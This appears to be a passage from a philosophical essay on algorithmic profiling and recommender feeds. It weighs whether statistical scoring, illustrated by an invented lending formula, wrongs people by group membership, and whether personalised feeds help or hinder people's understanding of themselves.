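In his reply, *(What) Are Stereotyping and Discrimination?* (2021), Madva points out that people need some generalisations about groups to notice injustice, for example that American police are more likely to stop Black drivers. He would rather people took care in acting on such beliefs than tried not to think them. His point also applies to profiling, since an auditor who calculates default rates by race may be looking for discrimination. Beeghly's argument applies only to the employees who read a program's scores, because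 the program itself has no thoughts.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, even if nobody has a hostile thought. Under apartheid, for example, South African prisons made Black prisoners wear shorts and gave white and Asian prisoners long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but they were what boys wore. Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, recommends the theory for algorithms because it applies even if the victims do not feel demeaned and nobody meant to demean them. People may not feel demeaned by a program because they often do not know how it has sorted them.

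But Hellman also thinks social context determines what is demeaning. A program that sends worse offers to people it classifies as Black repeats an insult with a long history. Group 4,117 on the video site has no history and no public meaning, so it is hard to see how putting Dev in it could be demeaning.

The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, finds a related ambiguity in US Supreme Court rulings. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), a prosecutor had removed Black jurors from the trial of a white man. The majority ruled that race could not serve as a proxy for a juror's bias. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that all groups have their sympathies and that removing a juror implied no dishonour. According to Eidelson, the majority left unclear whether the insult of removing jurors because of their race came from social conventions about what counts as respectful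 or from something more basic.

A score that nobody sees cannot breach a convention about how to show respect, so anyone who thinks it disrespects people has to identify something else wrong with it. One possibility, from Valentini's account, is that people lose influence over how others see them. Whether a score causes that loss depends on how the organisation calculates it.

### When conduct can still change the outcome

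Suppose a lender uses this invented formula:

risk score = w × group average + (1 − w) × own record

The group average is the share of payments that similar borrowers have missed, and the applicant's own record is the share the applicant has missed. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the group average counts. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.20. Nadia has missed 5% of her payments, but similar borrowers have missed 30%.

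If w is 0.8, Nadia scores 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, and the lender refuses her. If she had never missed a payment, she would have scored 0.24, and the lender would still have refused her. If w is 0.5, she scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 and gets the loan.

| Weight on the group (w) | Nadia's score | Score with a perfect record | Worst record with which Nadia could get the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
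| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.24 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 5% missed |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 10% missed |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 17.5% missed |

With a perfect record, the score is 0.30 × w, which is above 0.20 whenever w is more than two-thirds. Beyond that point, nobody in Nadia's group can get a loan by paying on time. The lender could still truthfully tell Nadia that it had considered her record, because the record changes her score, even though it cannot change the decision.

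The same lender puts other applicants in Al's position. If an applicant's group has missed only 10% of its payments and w is 0.8, the score is 0.08 + 0.2 × own record. The applicant could have missed 60% of their own payments and still get the loan, because others in the group paid reliably. Someone in Nadia's group who has missed 40% of their own payments resembles Tom. The lender would refuse this person at any value of w, so their record justifies the refusal, but with w at 0.8 the lender would have refused them even if their record were perfect.

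Nadia's conduct also affects the group average, but only negligibly. In a group of 5,000 borrowers with equally long records, a perfect record would lower the average by 0.05 ÷ 5,000, or 0.00001. She might have more effect on the decision by changing groups. If the lender groups people by where they shop, and she knows this, she could start shopping where good payers shop. Her conduct would then affect the decision, but the lender would learn nothing from it about whether she pays her debts. The power Valentini describes is the power to show one's character, so being able to change the score is not enough.

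A high value of w can be reasonable. Six months of perfect payments are weak evidence, and a lender may be right to rely mostly on the group until it knows more. For example, it could set w at 24 ÷ (24 + n), where n is the number of months in the applicant's record. After six months w would be 0.8. After twelve it would be two-thirds, and an applicant with a perfect record would score 0.20 and get the loan. Conduct counts under this rule, but only after a time. But if Nadia needs a loan to start a record, she will never reach twelve months unless the lender also counts something else, such as rent payments.

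### What treating someone as an individual requires

Nadia might complain that the lender has not treated her as an individual. Erin Beeghly's "What's Wrong with Stereotyping?" (2025), a post about her book of the same name, describes a photograph of Barbara Gittings, an early American gay rights activist, at a rally in the 1960s. Gittings is holding a sign to demand that homosexuals be judged as individuals. At the time, the federal government dismissed gay employees as security risks and police raided gay bars.

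The demand to be treated as an individual is hard to state precisely. If it means never judging anyone by a group they seem to belong to, it forbids too much. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, calls this the problem of absurdity. She imagines a lost five-year-old in a supermarket who sees a person in uniform, assumes the person works there and expects help. The child does nothing wrong by judging a stranger on apparent group membership.

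Two definitions avoid this problem. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using "all relevant information, statistical or non-statistical" that is reasonably available. On this view, one ought to consider facts about a person's group, which may be more informative than anything else. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also accepts generalisations but thinks the requirement is one of respect. According to Beeghly, he holds that those who judge a person must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their life, and must not belittle the person's capacity to make their own choices.

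In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen describe a case that is wrong under both definitions. Parker, who runs admissions at a college, rejects Muhammad because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. For Lippert-Rasmussen, Parker's mistake is to neglect better information, such as the CV on his desk. For Eidelson, it matters that the neglected information is about what Muhammad has chosen to do.

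The definitions give different answers when the better information is not about the person's choices. Hinsch argues in *Differences That Make a Difference* that sound statistics require using the most specific group for which there is relevant evidence. Suppose Nadia is a self-employed woman in a neighbourhood with many defaults, but self-employed women there have missed only 8% of their payments. With w still at 0.8, her score falls to 0.064 + 0.01 = 0.074, and she gets the loan. She could now have missed up to 68% of her own payments and still got it. The lender has more information and judges her more accurately, but her own conduct has the same weight in the formula as before.

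Eidelson makes a similar distinction with dogs. If officials ban a dangerous breed, the owner of a gentle dog can reasonably ask them to assess it separately, since a blanket ban is inaccurate and unfair. People who ask to be treated as individuals often want both a finer assessment and respect for a standing that dogs do not have. Munch and Knudsen quote Eidelson's objection that Lippert-Rasmussen's definition turns this request into a general demand for "epistemic conscientiousness", or care with evidence.

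A supporter of Lippert-Rasmussen could answer that Nadia should want the lender to use evidence carefully. If her record is short and 0.8 is the most accurate weight, then 0.25 is the best estimate of her risk. A lender that used a weight of 0.5 to give her more of a say would accept people who, on its best estimate, will miss a quarter of their payments, though its limit was a fifth. Other borrowers might have to pay higher interest rates as a result.

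How far Eidelson disagrees depends on what "reasonable weight" means. If it means the weight the evidence deserves, a lender that correctly uses 0.8 meets his condition, even though no record would have changed the outcome for Nadia. If it means enough weight for her conduct to make a difference, the lender has to give up some accuracy. Supporters of the second reading need to say how much, and who would be worse off as a result.

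Beeghly argues that using all available information cannot be the whole test, because some people have very little. She imagines a man who grew up in a sect that taught him that gay people were paedophiles. He sees gay protesters from a bus and silently applies the stereotype to them. He may have had no reasonable way of learning better, so on Lippert-Rasmussen's definition he could be treating the protesters as individuals. Beeghly thinks he still wrongs them. Businesses have less excuse for lacking information, because they choose what to collect. A lender that has never asked about rent can say that it had no information about Nadia's rent.

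A probability seems to satisfy Eidelson's condition about belittling people's choices. Beeghly imagines someone who predicts that she will pick up a baby at a party because biology compels women to love babies. That prediction implies that she has no choice, whereas a prediction that she probably will, because most women do, leaves the choice to her. Similarly, a score of 0.25 does not imply that Nadia is bound to miss payments. But people may forget this when they use the score. Kohl and Eisler (2021), in *The Pixelated Person*, warn that organisations often treat a highly likely prediction as an established fact.

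Valentini accepts much of Eidelson's view but thinks it misses some cases. If a boss spreads lies about a conscientious employee, her colleagues may weigh the evidence carefully and still think badly of her, because the evidence is false. The same could happen in lending if a stranger's missed payments were recorded on Nadia's file. A lender that gave the file full weight would be trying to judge her by her conduct, but she would still be unable to show that she pays her debts.

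Munch and Knudsen object that disrespecting someone's autonomy is different from disregarding their individuality. Locking someone up without cause violates their autonomy, but it doesn't have to involve treating them as interchangeable with anyone else. They propose treating people as the kind of agents they are, which sometimes means treating them as members of a group that acts together. If Nadia ran a business with two partners and the three decided not to repay a loan, it would be fair to hold the partnership's record against her. But the borrowers in her risk group have never decided anything together, so their missed payments are not her acts, even though they are evidence about her.

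### The objection that all judgement generalises

Any expectation about a person draws on experience of other people, and defenders of profiling regard this as their strongest point. Hinsch argues that statistical knowledge of groups and knowledge of an individual do not differ in kind. Even Nadia's own record helps the lender predict whether she will pay only because people who paid in the past have generally gone on paying. Hinsch writes that the plea "Don't judge me by my group" leads to "Don't judge me by my past", which nobody could accept as a general rule.

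Kohl and Eisler add that even a profile drawn only from someone's own data involves comparison with others. A program can infer depression from a person's social media posts only if it can compare them with posts by many other people, some depressed and some not. Basing predictions on someone's past can also deny their freedom, because it assumes that they will not change.

The objection shows that generalising is not wrong in itself, but neither Eidelson nor Valentini claims that it is. They care whether a judgement is based on things the person did. Both halves of the lender's formula generalise, but Nadia made her own record and can add to it next month, while the group average will stay at about 0.30 whatever she does. Her past would also limit her less if the lender gave recent payments more weight than old ones.

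Defenders can also point to the benefits of judging by simple rules. Kohl and Eisler rely on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues that everyone uses generalisations, as when travellers choose an airline by its safety record. He also argues that applying one rule to all is part of what equality means. Kohl and Eisler suggest that when a rule is visible, people can help shape how others see them. A student who knows that employers look at grades can work to get good grades, and someone who knows what people associate with tattoos can decide whether to get one.

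Anyone who uses that last defence accepts that having a say is valuable. The defence justifies a rule only if people know what the rule is and can do something about the trait it uses. Grades meet both conditions, while the average of an unnamed group of borrowers meets neither. Kohl and Eisler themselves criticise big-data profiling for being opaque and for strengthening the organisations that already have the most power.

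### Whether people would judge worse

If the lender scrapped its formula, a bank manager would have to decide, and might be more prejudiced than any program. Hinsch thinks profiling could be fairer than intuition because programs can use many more facts, and because people write them deliberately and can check what they do. Kohl and Eisler report evidence that simple weighted checklists lead to better decisions than experience and intuition.

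Human stereotypes can also lead people to discount evidence against them. Blum's Jim doubts what he sees when a Finnish American behaves honestly. Valentini describes societies where people assume that no woman can be both a good mother and an effective leader, so a woman who is both may be unable to convince anyone of it. A manager like Jim might explain away Nadia's good record, whereas the formula at least counts it as 5%.

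This is a good reason to prefer a formula to a manager like Jim, but not to prefer a weight of 0.8 to one of 0.5, since a computer can apply either weight. The finding about checklists suggests that lenders could use a short list of factors that applicants understand and control, and still decide at least as well as their staff do now.

Programs may also leave people with fewer alternatives. Hinsch says that computational profiling differs from ordinary prejudice mainly in its scale and predictive power. Suppose the managers of five banks each have an even chance of refusing Nadia and decide independently. The chance that all five refuse her is one in 32, or about 3%. If all five banks use the same score and the same cutoff, a refusal from one means a refusal from all of them. In Valentini's terms, the damage is then less local, because Nadia lacks influence over a larger audience. This could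 happen even if the shared score were more accurate than any of the managers.

### Estimates, verdicts and unfair use

Valentini thinks statistical discrimination can be acceptable. Saying that members of a group are more likely to be dangerous does not imply that any particular member is. Car insurers charge young men more because young men have more accidents, but they do not treat each young man as reckless, and everyone understands that the average may not fit him. She accepts this practice because assessing every driver would be costly and intrusive. If insurers could measure individual attitudes to risk cheaply and without invading privacy too much, she thinks they should. This may now be more feasible, since Kohl and Eisler include driving behaviour in the data that smart devices collect, but the devices also increase the intrusion.

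Valentini judges racial profiling, as police often practise it, differently. She quotes a Black man who was jogging through his mostly white neighbourhood near Boston when an officer pointed a gun at him, forced him to the ground and demanded his identity papers. There had been no crime, and the officer eventually let him go, but he had treated the man as a criminal before he had done anything, when a polite question would have been enough. Valentini thinks such treatment is wrong in at least one respect even if profiling makes other people safer. A parent in Ontario described the effect profiling can have on a child whom others expect to be bad: "what is the point of behaving well anyway".

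Nadia's case lies between these two. The lender has made an estimate, like the insurer, and has not threatened her. But Valentini excuses statistical estimates partly on the ground that the final judgement of a person will respond to their conduct, and an automatic refusal is final. A young driver who pays the higher premium can still show that he drives safely, whereas Nadia cannot show that she would repay a loan she never receives. But if no employee reads the score, she may have no public identity at the bank, in which case the refusal does not deny her a say in how the staff see her, although she still loses the loan. Valentini's account therefore applies most clearly when people see the score and believe it.

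Hinsch argues that bad profiling is wrong because it is used unfairly, not because of the computation behind it. He defines wrongful discrimination as a social practice whose rules impose unreasonable burdens on some people. A burden is unreasonable if the benefits do not justify it when everyone's interests count at least equally. On this definition, the lender's formula might be harmless for choosing adverts but indefensible for allocating housing. He adds that it is unfair to use even a sound profile against someone if one knows, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about them. He compares the duty to avoid this to what Aristotle called equity, the readiness to depart from a good rule in a case it does not fit.

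Valentini could agree with most of this, because she too objects to how people use statistics, but two disagreements remain. Hinsch's duty protects people whom a profile misdescribes, but not someone like Tom, who receives the right verdict from a judge who would have reached it anyway. Hinsch also requires a serious burden, so he would have to decide whether losing influence is a burden to someone who never feels the loss. Al's case supports the view that it is, but only for readers who share Valentini's reaction to the case.

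It is also difficult to separate use from computation as neatly as Hinsch does. Either a person chooses w, or a program sets it to the value that produces the fewest errors. If a program sets it, a perfect record may no longer be enough for Nadia's group, even though nobody at the bank decided this. Reinhardt calls the wider problem emergent discrimination, in which harmful patterns arise from combinations of data that seemed harmless. A manager who then uses the score in good faith is applying an unfair rule that the calculation produced.

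Beeghly's book offers a way to combine these complaints. She argues that failing to treat people as individuals is only ever part of what is wrong with stereotyping, and that the wrongs tend to occur in clusters. According to Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, the others include prejudice, harm, disrespect, and damage to equality and freedom. The jogger near Boston suffered nearly all of them. Nadia has lost money and influence, but nobody has insulted her. It is hard to find any of these wrongs when the video site puts Dev in group 4,117, although the site judges Dev by what Ana did.

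Puddifoot objects that a list of wrongs gives people little help when they disagree about whether an act is disrespectful or whether its benefits outweigh the disrespect. A lender and a refused borrower may well disagree about both. They could more easily agree on whether the borrower would have changed the outcome by acting differently, because anyone with access to the model can replace her record with a perfect one and see whether the lender would still refuse her.

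## Whether hidden categories block or aid self-understanding

Nadia has no access to the lender's model, so she cannot run that check. Most people profiled by programs are in her position. They see the results of a classification, such as a refusal or a run of adverts, but have to guess what the classification was. Milano and Prunkl argue that this can prevent people from making sense of their own experiences. Brown argues that the results can also prompt people to ask useful questions about who they are, though he agrees that secrecy makes the answers less reliable.

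### Carmita Wood and the missing concept

Milano and Prunkl build on the work of the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who in 2007 introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wronging people as knowers. One form is disbelieving a speaker because of prejudice against her sex or race. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which prejudice against a group leaves society without the concepts its members need to make sense of an important experience.

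Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who was sexually harassed before the term existed and could neither interpret nor express what had happened to her. She spoke to Lin Farley of Cornell University, who had been discussing unwanted sexual advances with the students in a seminar. Farley and the students eventually arrived at the term "sexual harassment" by comparing their experiences.

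According to Milano and Prunkl, a concept must pass through three stages before it helps anyone: somebody forms it, the wider society takes it up, and individuals apply it to their own lives. Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*, struggles with the last stage. She knows what sexual assault is, but after a man assaults her on a bus, she does not recognise it as sexual assault until her friends notice a change in her and ask about it.

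Milano and Prunkl claim that personalised systems can obstruct all three stages through "epistemic fragmentation", in which people know little or nothing about what others see. People in a seminar room hear the same talk and know who else is there, but someone watching YouTube's recommended videos doesn't know what the site recommends to anyone else. A woman who sees adverts only for low-paid jobs may therefore never wonder whether other people see better ones.

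The argument needs four premises:

1. People learn to name and recognise a wrong by comparing their experiences.
2. Personalisation keeps people from knowing what others see.
3. People who lack this knowledge cannot work out together how profiling harms them.
4. The resulting ignorance does most damage to groups that are already disadvantaged, which makes it an injustice and not just bad luck.

### What comparing experiences can reveal

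Wood's story supports the premise about comparison, but people can also discover a wrong in other ways. Milano and Prunkl cite researchers who found in 2015 that setting a user's gender to "female" in Google's advertising settings led to fewer adverts for highly paid jobs. Scientists found the fault in the US health-care algorithm during routine statistical checks on hospital data. The people affected did not raise the alarm in either case. That fits the claim that they were unaware of the problem, but it also shows that outsiders can detect a pattern without anyone comparing experiences. The people affected then depend on somebody with access to the data deciding to investigate.

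Comparing experiences might not have helped much anyway. Suppose a site shows an advert for a well-paid job to 30% of men and 20% of women. If one man and one woman compare what they saw, there is a 62% chance that both or neither saw it, a 24% chance that only the man did, and a 14% chance that only the woman did. They would learn almost nothing about whether the site shows the advert to men more often. But a researcher with records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women would expect about 300 and 200 to have seen it, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

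Wood could recognise harassment in her own experience once she had the word for it. Women who miss out on the job advert already have the word "discrimination", but cannot tell from their own screens that it applies. Milano and Prunkl accept that the concept exists in this case. Their argument is therefore most convincing about the last stage, where people fail to apply a concept they already have, and figures would help these women most.

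Whether personalisation prevents new concepts from forming is harder to judge, because people can usually identify a missing concept only after someone has supplied it. At least one new concept has appeared recently. The University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) describes a study in which Justin Ellis and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic outing" for cases where a platform infers that a user is LGBTQ+ and reveals this through what appears on their screen. They interviewed 20 LGBTQ+ adults aged 18 to 60 and found that algorithmic outing often happens in places such as cafés and public transport, where other people can see the screen.

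Like Farley's seminar, the interviews brought together people's separate experiences. So personalisation does not stop people from forming concepts, though here, too, a researcher had to collect the cases.

The premise about isolation is too strong. *Discussing the Role of TikTok Sharing Practices in Everyday Social Life* (2024), based on fieldwork with young adults in Britain, describes sharing clips with friends, both at a distance and in the same room, as a crucial part of using TikTok. But people send each other funny or touching videos, so they learn something about what a friend's feed contains and little about what it leaves out, such as a job advert the friend was never shown.

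The argument depends heavily on its premise about disadvantage, because personalisation hides rich people's profiles from them too. Milano and Prunkl reason that groups who already face discrimination suffer most from unfair profiling, and so lose most when they cannot detect it. This is plausible for job adverts and health care. But isolation can also protect members of these groups. For example, a teenager with hostile parents is safer with a feed that nobody else can inspect. Milano and Prunkl concede that anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear of the consequences, and some of the people Ellis interviewed had used their feeds to explore their identity in private.

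### What users believe the feed knows

People who cannot see how a feed works still form theories about it. For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American TikTok users about their "folk theories", or informal explanations of how a system behaves. The researchers use the name Identity Strainer Theory for the belief that the algorithm recognises people's social identities and filters out those of marginalised groups. Some users changed how they used the app so that its picture of them would match how they saw themselves. They also resisted the filtering they believed was happening, both individually and collectively.

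*Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* adds to this theory by drawing on the experiences of Black femme video creators. It describes the platform as confining them to narrow stories about Black women. In Appiah's terms, they felt that the platform rewarded a script.

These users described a shared harm and acted on it, which the argument about isolation suggests they could not do. But they may have been wrong about the cause. Suppose a creator's videos about race average 2,000 views and her cooking videos average 5,000. The platform may be suppressing the videos about race, or viewers may be scrolling past them. If ten other creators report the same gap, more people will believe the platform is responsible, but both explanations will fit the evidence as well as before.

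Shared theories can also leave out the people responsible. Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* describes teenagers debating what TikTok's algorithm rewards, which it calls "collective guesswork". They rarely guess about the people who build and run the system. Unlike Farley's students, who named something that men did to women, people who complain about "the algorithm" don't identify anyone who could be asked to stop.

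Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, are more optimistic. They argue that people can judge a program's effects without seeing inside it. Gig workers, for example, have developed tactics for exploiting Uber's surge pricing without seeing the code. Other people ask ChatGPT to describe them, then dispute the description, edit it and show it to friends.

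In both examples, people can see some of the system's results. A driver can try a tactic and find out the same evening whether it works, and a ChatGPT user can read a text and dispute it. But the woman who never sees the job advert has nothing to test or dispute. Longo and Kudina are right that people can make sense of an opaque system, but they do this best when its results are quick and visible.

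Some users feel little need for a theory because the feed seems so accurate. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Crystal*, interviewed 24 students at a university and two community colleges in California. Most of the students believed that TikTok had learned who they were from their behaviour. One woman, whose interests included theatre, pets and horses, called its accuracy "pretty insane". The students valued a feed that reflected many sides of them, and they wanted to correct it when it didn't.

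Judging a feed by how well it matches one's self-concept is a reasonable way to get an enjoyable feed but a poor way to learn anything new about oneself, because every surprise will seem like a fault. Some surprises are faults, though. *We're not all construction workers* (2024), which drew on 19 interviews and 59 survey responses, found that Latinx TikTok users built feeds that affirmed their identity, but violent and stereotyped videos interrupted them.

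Correcting a feed can also be hard. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) used TikTok test accounts whose apparent interests the researchers controlled. The feed responded to signs of both interest and disinterest. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to remove a topic, but the option is buried in the interface. Once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest, the unwanted topic filled many of their feeds again. The accounts had no real interests, so a topic's return is not good evidence of a lasting interest, though a user might well read it that way.

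### Recommendations that prompt a question

Brown focuses on two parts of authenticity, or being true to oneself. The first is acting on the desires that a person endorses on reflection. Recommenders often frustrate this because they respond to what people click on, not to what they would like to want. The second is self-understanding. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. When a colleague asks whether she always saw herself doing this work, she thinks about it and realises that she wants to be a painter. The colleague has helped her understand herself without telling her who she is.

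Brown thinks a feed can prompt the same kind of reflection. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose attraction to men has never played much part in his life. Hao notices that many of the posts he sees are aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he must behave like one of them, and begins to want to explore that side of himself and be open about it.

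Brown's real example is the BBC journalist Ellie House, who recalls in *How did Netflix know I was gay before I did?* (2023) that she considered herself straight until her second year at university. In the months before she realised she was bisexual, Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian or bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". Friends of a similar age and background, with similar viewing histories, had never heard of the series. She could tell that her recommendations were unusual only because she knew what her friends were getting, which is further evidence that people do compare their recommendations.

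Brown writes that the recommendations sparked House's reflection on her sexuality, but House's own account is less clear. She describes her discovery as a "separate realisation" that came a few months later, so the recommendations may have prompted it or may only have reflected the same signs sooner. She found no label for her sexuality in the data she obtained from eight large platforms. Spotify told the BBC that its algorithms do not predict sexual orientation from what people listen to. She may have belonged to an opaque category of people with similar viewing habits and supplied the word "bisexual" herself.

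Other people credit their feeds. Several of Ellis's interviewees said the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did, which some found validating and others frightening. Argyle (2024), in *Clocked by the App*, interviewed five TikTok users in Canada who had each discovered an aspect of their queer identity on the app. Heggestad, in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, objects that such stories emphasise the technology and overlook everything else that contributed. A user who comes out after months of watching bisexual women talk about their lives has learned from those women, even though an algorithm recommended their videos.

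These interviews cannot show how often a feed is right, because researchers chose people who had something to report. Suppose that, of 10,000 people who consider themselves straight, 200 will later realise that they are bisexual. An app fills the feeds of 60% of these 200 with queer videos, and does the same to 5% of the other 9,800. The feed is then a true hint for 120 people and a false one for 490. Someone who gets such a feed has about a 20% chance of later realising that they are bisexual, compared with 2% for someone picked at random from the 10,000. They could sensibly wonder whether they are bisexual, but it would be rash to conclude it from the feed.

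The 120 also have a better story to tell. If all of them post about it and only one in ten of the 490 do, readers will find 120 stories of insight and 49 of error, even though errors were four times as common. Still, the magazine Real Life reported that a Twitter search for "TikTok thinks I'm" turned up many people bemused that the app had mistaken their identity.

### How Farah came to fight a trait she never had

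Brown invented another case to show how a feed can mislead. Farah comes from a conservative Muslim family but now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Much of what she sees online is aimed at conservative Muslim women, so she concludes that she must be behaving like one. Annoyed with herself, she tries harder to see progressive friends and avoid her relatives. But if Farah lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, and the program chose the posts mainly because of her address, she has distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she never had.

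Such a mistake could easily happen, because apps like TikTok and YouTube recommend posts partly by location, according to The Advocate's report on Ellis's study. Hao might have made the same mistake if he lives in San Francisco's Castro district, where many LGBTQ+ people live. It would have harmed him less than it harmed Farah, because he already knew he was bisexual and only had to decide what that meant to him, while her false belief was about the thing she was trying to change.

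Farah's case also brings the two arguments together. She knows that companies target people by location but does not realise that this has happened to her, which is what Milano and Prunkl mean by failing to apply a concept. If she showed her feed to a neighbour who wasn't Muslim, and the neighbour's was full of the same posts, she would have good reason to suspect that she had been targeted by her address. One conversation might be enough, because she would only need to compare what two people in the same street see, rather than detect a difference of ten percentage points between men and women.

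Brown thinks companies should explain their recommendations, and that the usual explanation, that "users like you" enjoyed something, is worthless. Farah needs to know how those users resemble her. If the app told her that 12 of the last 40 posts it showed her were for conservative Muslims, and that the number would have been 3 if she had lived elsewhere, she could see that her behaviour had little effect on the number.

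Explanations can also create a new risk of exposure, though. Brown suggests that an app might tell users that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask whether they would like more. This would give House a clear question to think about, but it would also spell out what a run of videos had only implied, on a screen that others may be able to see. The people Ellis interviewed were already browsing cautiously in public for fear of exposure.

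### Whether listening to a program means giving up the question

In *Listening to algorithms*, the philosopher Casey Doyle (2024) thinks it is out of place to ask a program what is in one's own mind. Brown reports Doyle's example of the Amazon Halo, a health band that predicted its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. It would be strange to tell a friend "I'm angry" and, when asked why, to cite the band's prediction.

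Doyle compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. A defendant can object to being judged by what similar people have done, because that would be guilt by group membership. People feel entitled to be an exception to such generalisations, and Doyle thinks they feel the same about their own minds. Doyle favours explaining this through agentialism, the view that people have special authority about their own minds because they make them up and do not merely observe them. If someone asks a woman whether she thinks taxes should rise, she answers by thinking about taxes. If she instead looked up what women like her usually think and adopted that as her own view, she would have handed over a decision that was hers to make.

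Brown replies that neither Hao nor House did this. They used their feeds to raise questions that no recommender could answer, such as whether to explore their bisexuality. Brown notes that Doyle's argument applies only to people who take a program's output at face value, not to those who weigh it with other evidence. Brown adds that people can rationally make decisions about their own lives by reasoning from the experiences of similar people. Someone unsure about having a child may reasonably ask how parenthood has turned out for people like them, though philosophers disagree about this.

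The reply works for House but less well for Brown's invented cases, because Hao and Farah both accept without checking that they behave like a certain group. They then ask themselves questions, but they start from a conclusion they took from the feed. This limited deference is harder to notice than believing a health band, and it was enough to mislead Farah.

Doyle's argument is also stronger for some states of mind than for others. People decide what to believe and do by weighing reasons, but hardly anyone decides whom to find attractive that way. House had to discover whether she was attracted to women, and an unusual run of recommendations was relevant evidence. But, as Appiah says of identification generally, it was up to her whether to call herself bisexual, tell her friends or make it an important part of her life. She would still have to make these decisions even if a program predicted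 them correctly.

### Skills, choices and life stories

In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, the ethicist Muriel Leuenberger worries about even accurate recommenders. She begins with the problem of trust. If a friend suggests a date with his cousin Alex, one can ask what he thinks the two have in common, and consider whether he is drunk or just wants to be rid of a boring cousin for the evening. Users have few such ways to assess a recommender's competence or the intentions of the people behind it.

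Her main objection would remain even if people could trust the program completely. Like existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre, Leuenberger holds that people create their identities by choosing, and are responsible for doing so. People who rely on a program to tell them who they are treat identity as something to look up. She warns that people who always let it pick their music, career or political candidate "might eventually forget how to" choose for themselves. They may also become more fixed in their ways, because a poor choice can help people develop. For example, someone who moves to a city that makes them unhappy may take up a new hobby there.

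Leuenberger accepts that programs can act as a mirror, and that designers could in theory build recommenders to broaden people's horizons. Her claim about lost skills is a prediction, and she offers no measurements to support it. Many of the TikTok users interviewed tried to correct their feeds, which is evidence against the view that people passively accept what they see. But choosing among the videos an app offers may not maintain the skill of finding things without it, just as following a satnav attentively does not teach a driver to read a map.

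Relying on recommendations is also not new. Brown points out that people choose books, restaurants and even partners on the advice of friends, and regards such advice as an important source of self-knowledge. Since people have always had help in creating their identities, Leuenberger's worry has to be about how much they rely on programs and how little they can question those programs.

Cadelo (2026) argues in *Algorithmic identity and the narrative constitution of the self* that the problem lies in how programs handle a person's past. According to narrative theories of identity, people understand themselves by connecting events into a life story, which they revise as they go. A man who spent two years out of work might see them as the time when he looked after his dying father. A program that selects job adverts records only a gap, which it links to other facts about him by correlation rather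 than by the reasons that connect them in his own story.

He may also come to see those two years differently, at first as lost and later as the reason he became a nurse. Cadelo argues that users cannot revise the program's version of their past like this, and that a permanent record makes it harder to forget, which people sometimes need to do to change. The audit of TikTok suggests that the claim about revision is slightly too strong, since users can alter what a feed shows them, at least while they keep objecting. But the man cannot tell the program *why* there is a gap, and nothing he does from now on will add that reason to his data.

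Like Taylor, Cadelo thinks that people form their identities in dialogue with others, and she treats recommenders as taking part in that dialogue. They can do this well, as when a phone that groups old photographs reminds someone of a forgotten holiday, as a friend might, or a fitness app shows people who think they are active that they hardly move. But they can also do it badly. Cadelo cites Rikke, a 54-year-old woman who was "very offended" by adverts about retirement savings. The program may have had her age right, but she minded the implication that she was old and should be planning for the end of her working life.

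The comparison with dialogue is useful but incomplete. If Rikke's sister had brought up pensions, Rikke could have said she had no intention of retiring, and her sister might have seen her differently. Closing the advert might have stopped it from coming back, but nobody would have learned about her plans.

### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could settle them, at least in principle, without agreeing on what it means to understand oneself.

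| Question of fact | A study that would help |
|---|---|
| Can users detect unfair profiling by comparing what they see? | Give volunteers feeds with a known bias, let some of them compare, and see who notices it |
| How often does a surprising feed lead people to something true about themselves? | Follow users from before the surprise, including those who think nothing of it |
| Does relying on recommendations weaken people's ability to choose? | Switch them off for some users for several months, then ask everyone to choose without them |

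All three studies would leave other disagreements unresolved. Suppose an app had told House outright that she was bisexual, and she had believed it without thinking about it. Her belief would have been true, so she would have gained self-understanding if that simply means having true beliefs about oneself. Doyle, Leuenberger and Brown could agree that this happened and still judge it differently. For Doyle, she would have accepted a conclusion about her own mind on the wrong kind of evidence. For Leuenberger, she would have left to a program something that she should have worked out and taken responsibility for. Brown would want her to know why the app had reached that conclusion before she relied on it.

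Two further papers set a higher standard. *Better than they know themselves?* argues that people's limited and biased view of themselves is part of what makes them who they are, so a program that knew everything about a person but bypassed that view would not really know the person. *Epistemic media and critical knowledge about the self* argues that digital platforms, unlike earlier media through which people came to know themselves, leave out self-reflection. A feed, for example, works without the reflection that writing a diary requires.

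That is a fair description of how feeds work, but it doesn't show that feeds prevent reflection, since the people in these interviews did reflect on what they saw. Accepting a true label without thought can still harm self-determination because it bypasses a person's own reasons, but accepting one after thinking about it does no such harm, wherever the label came from.

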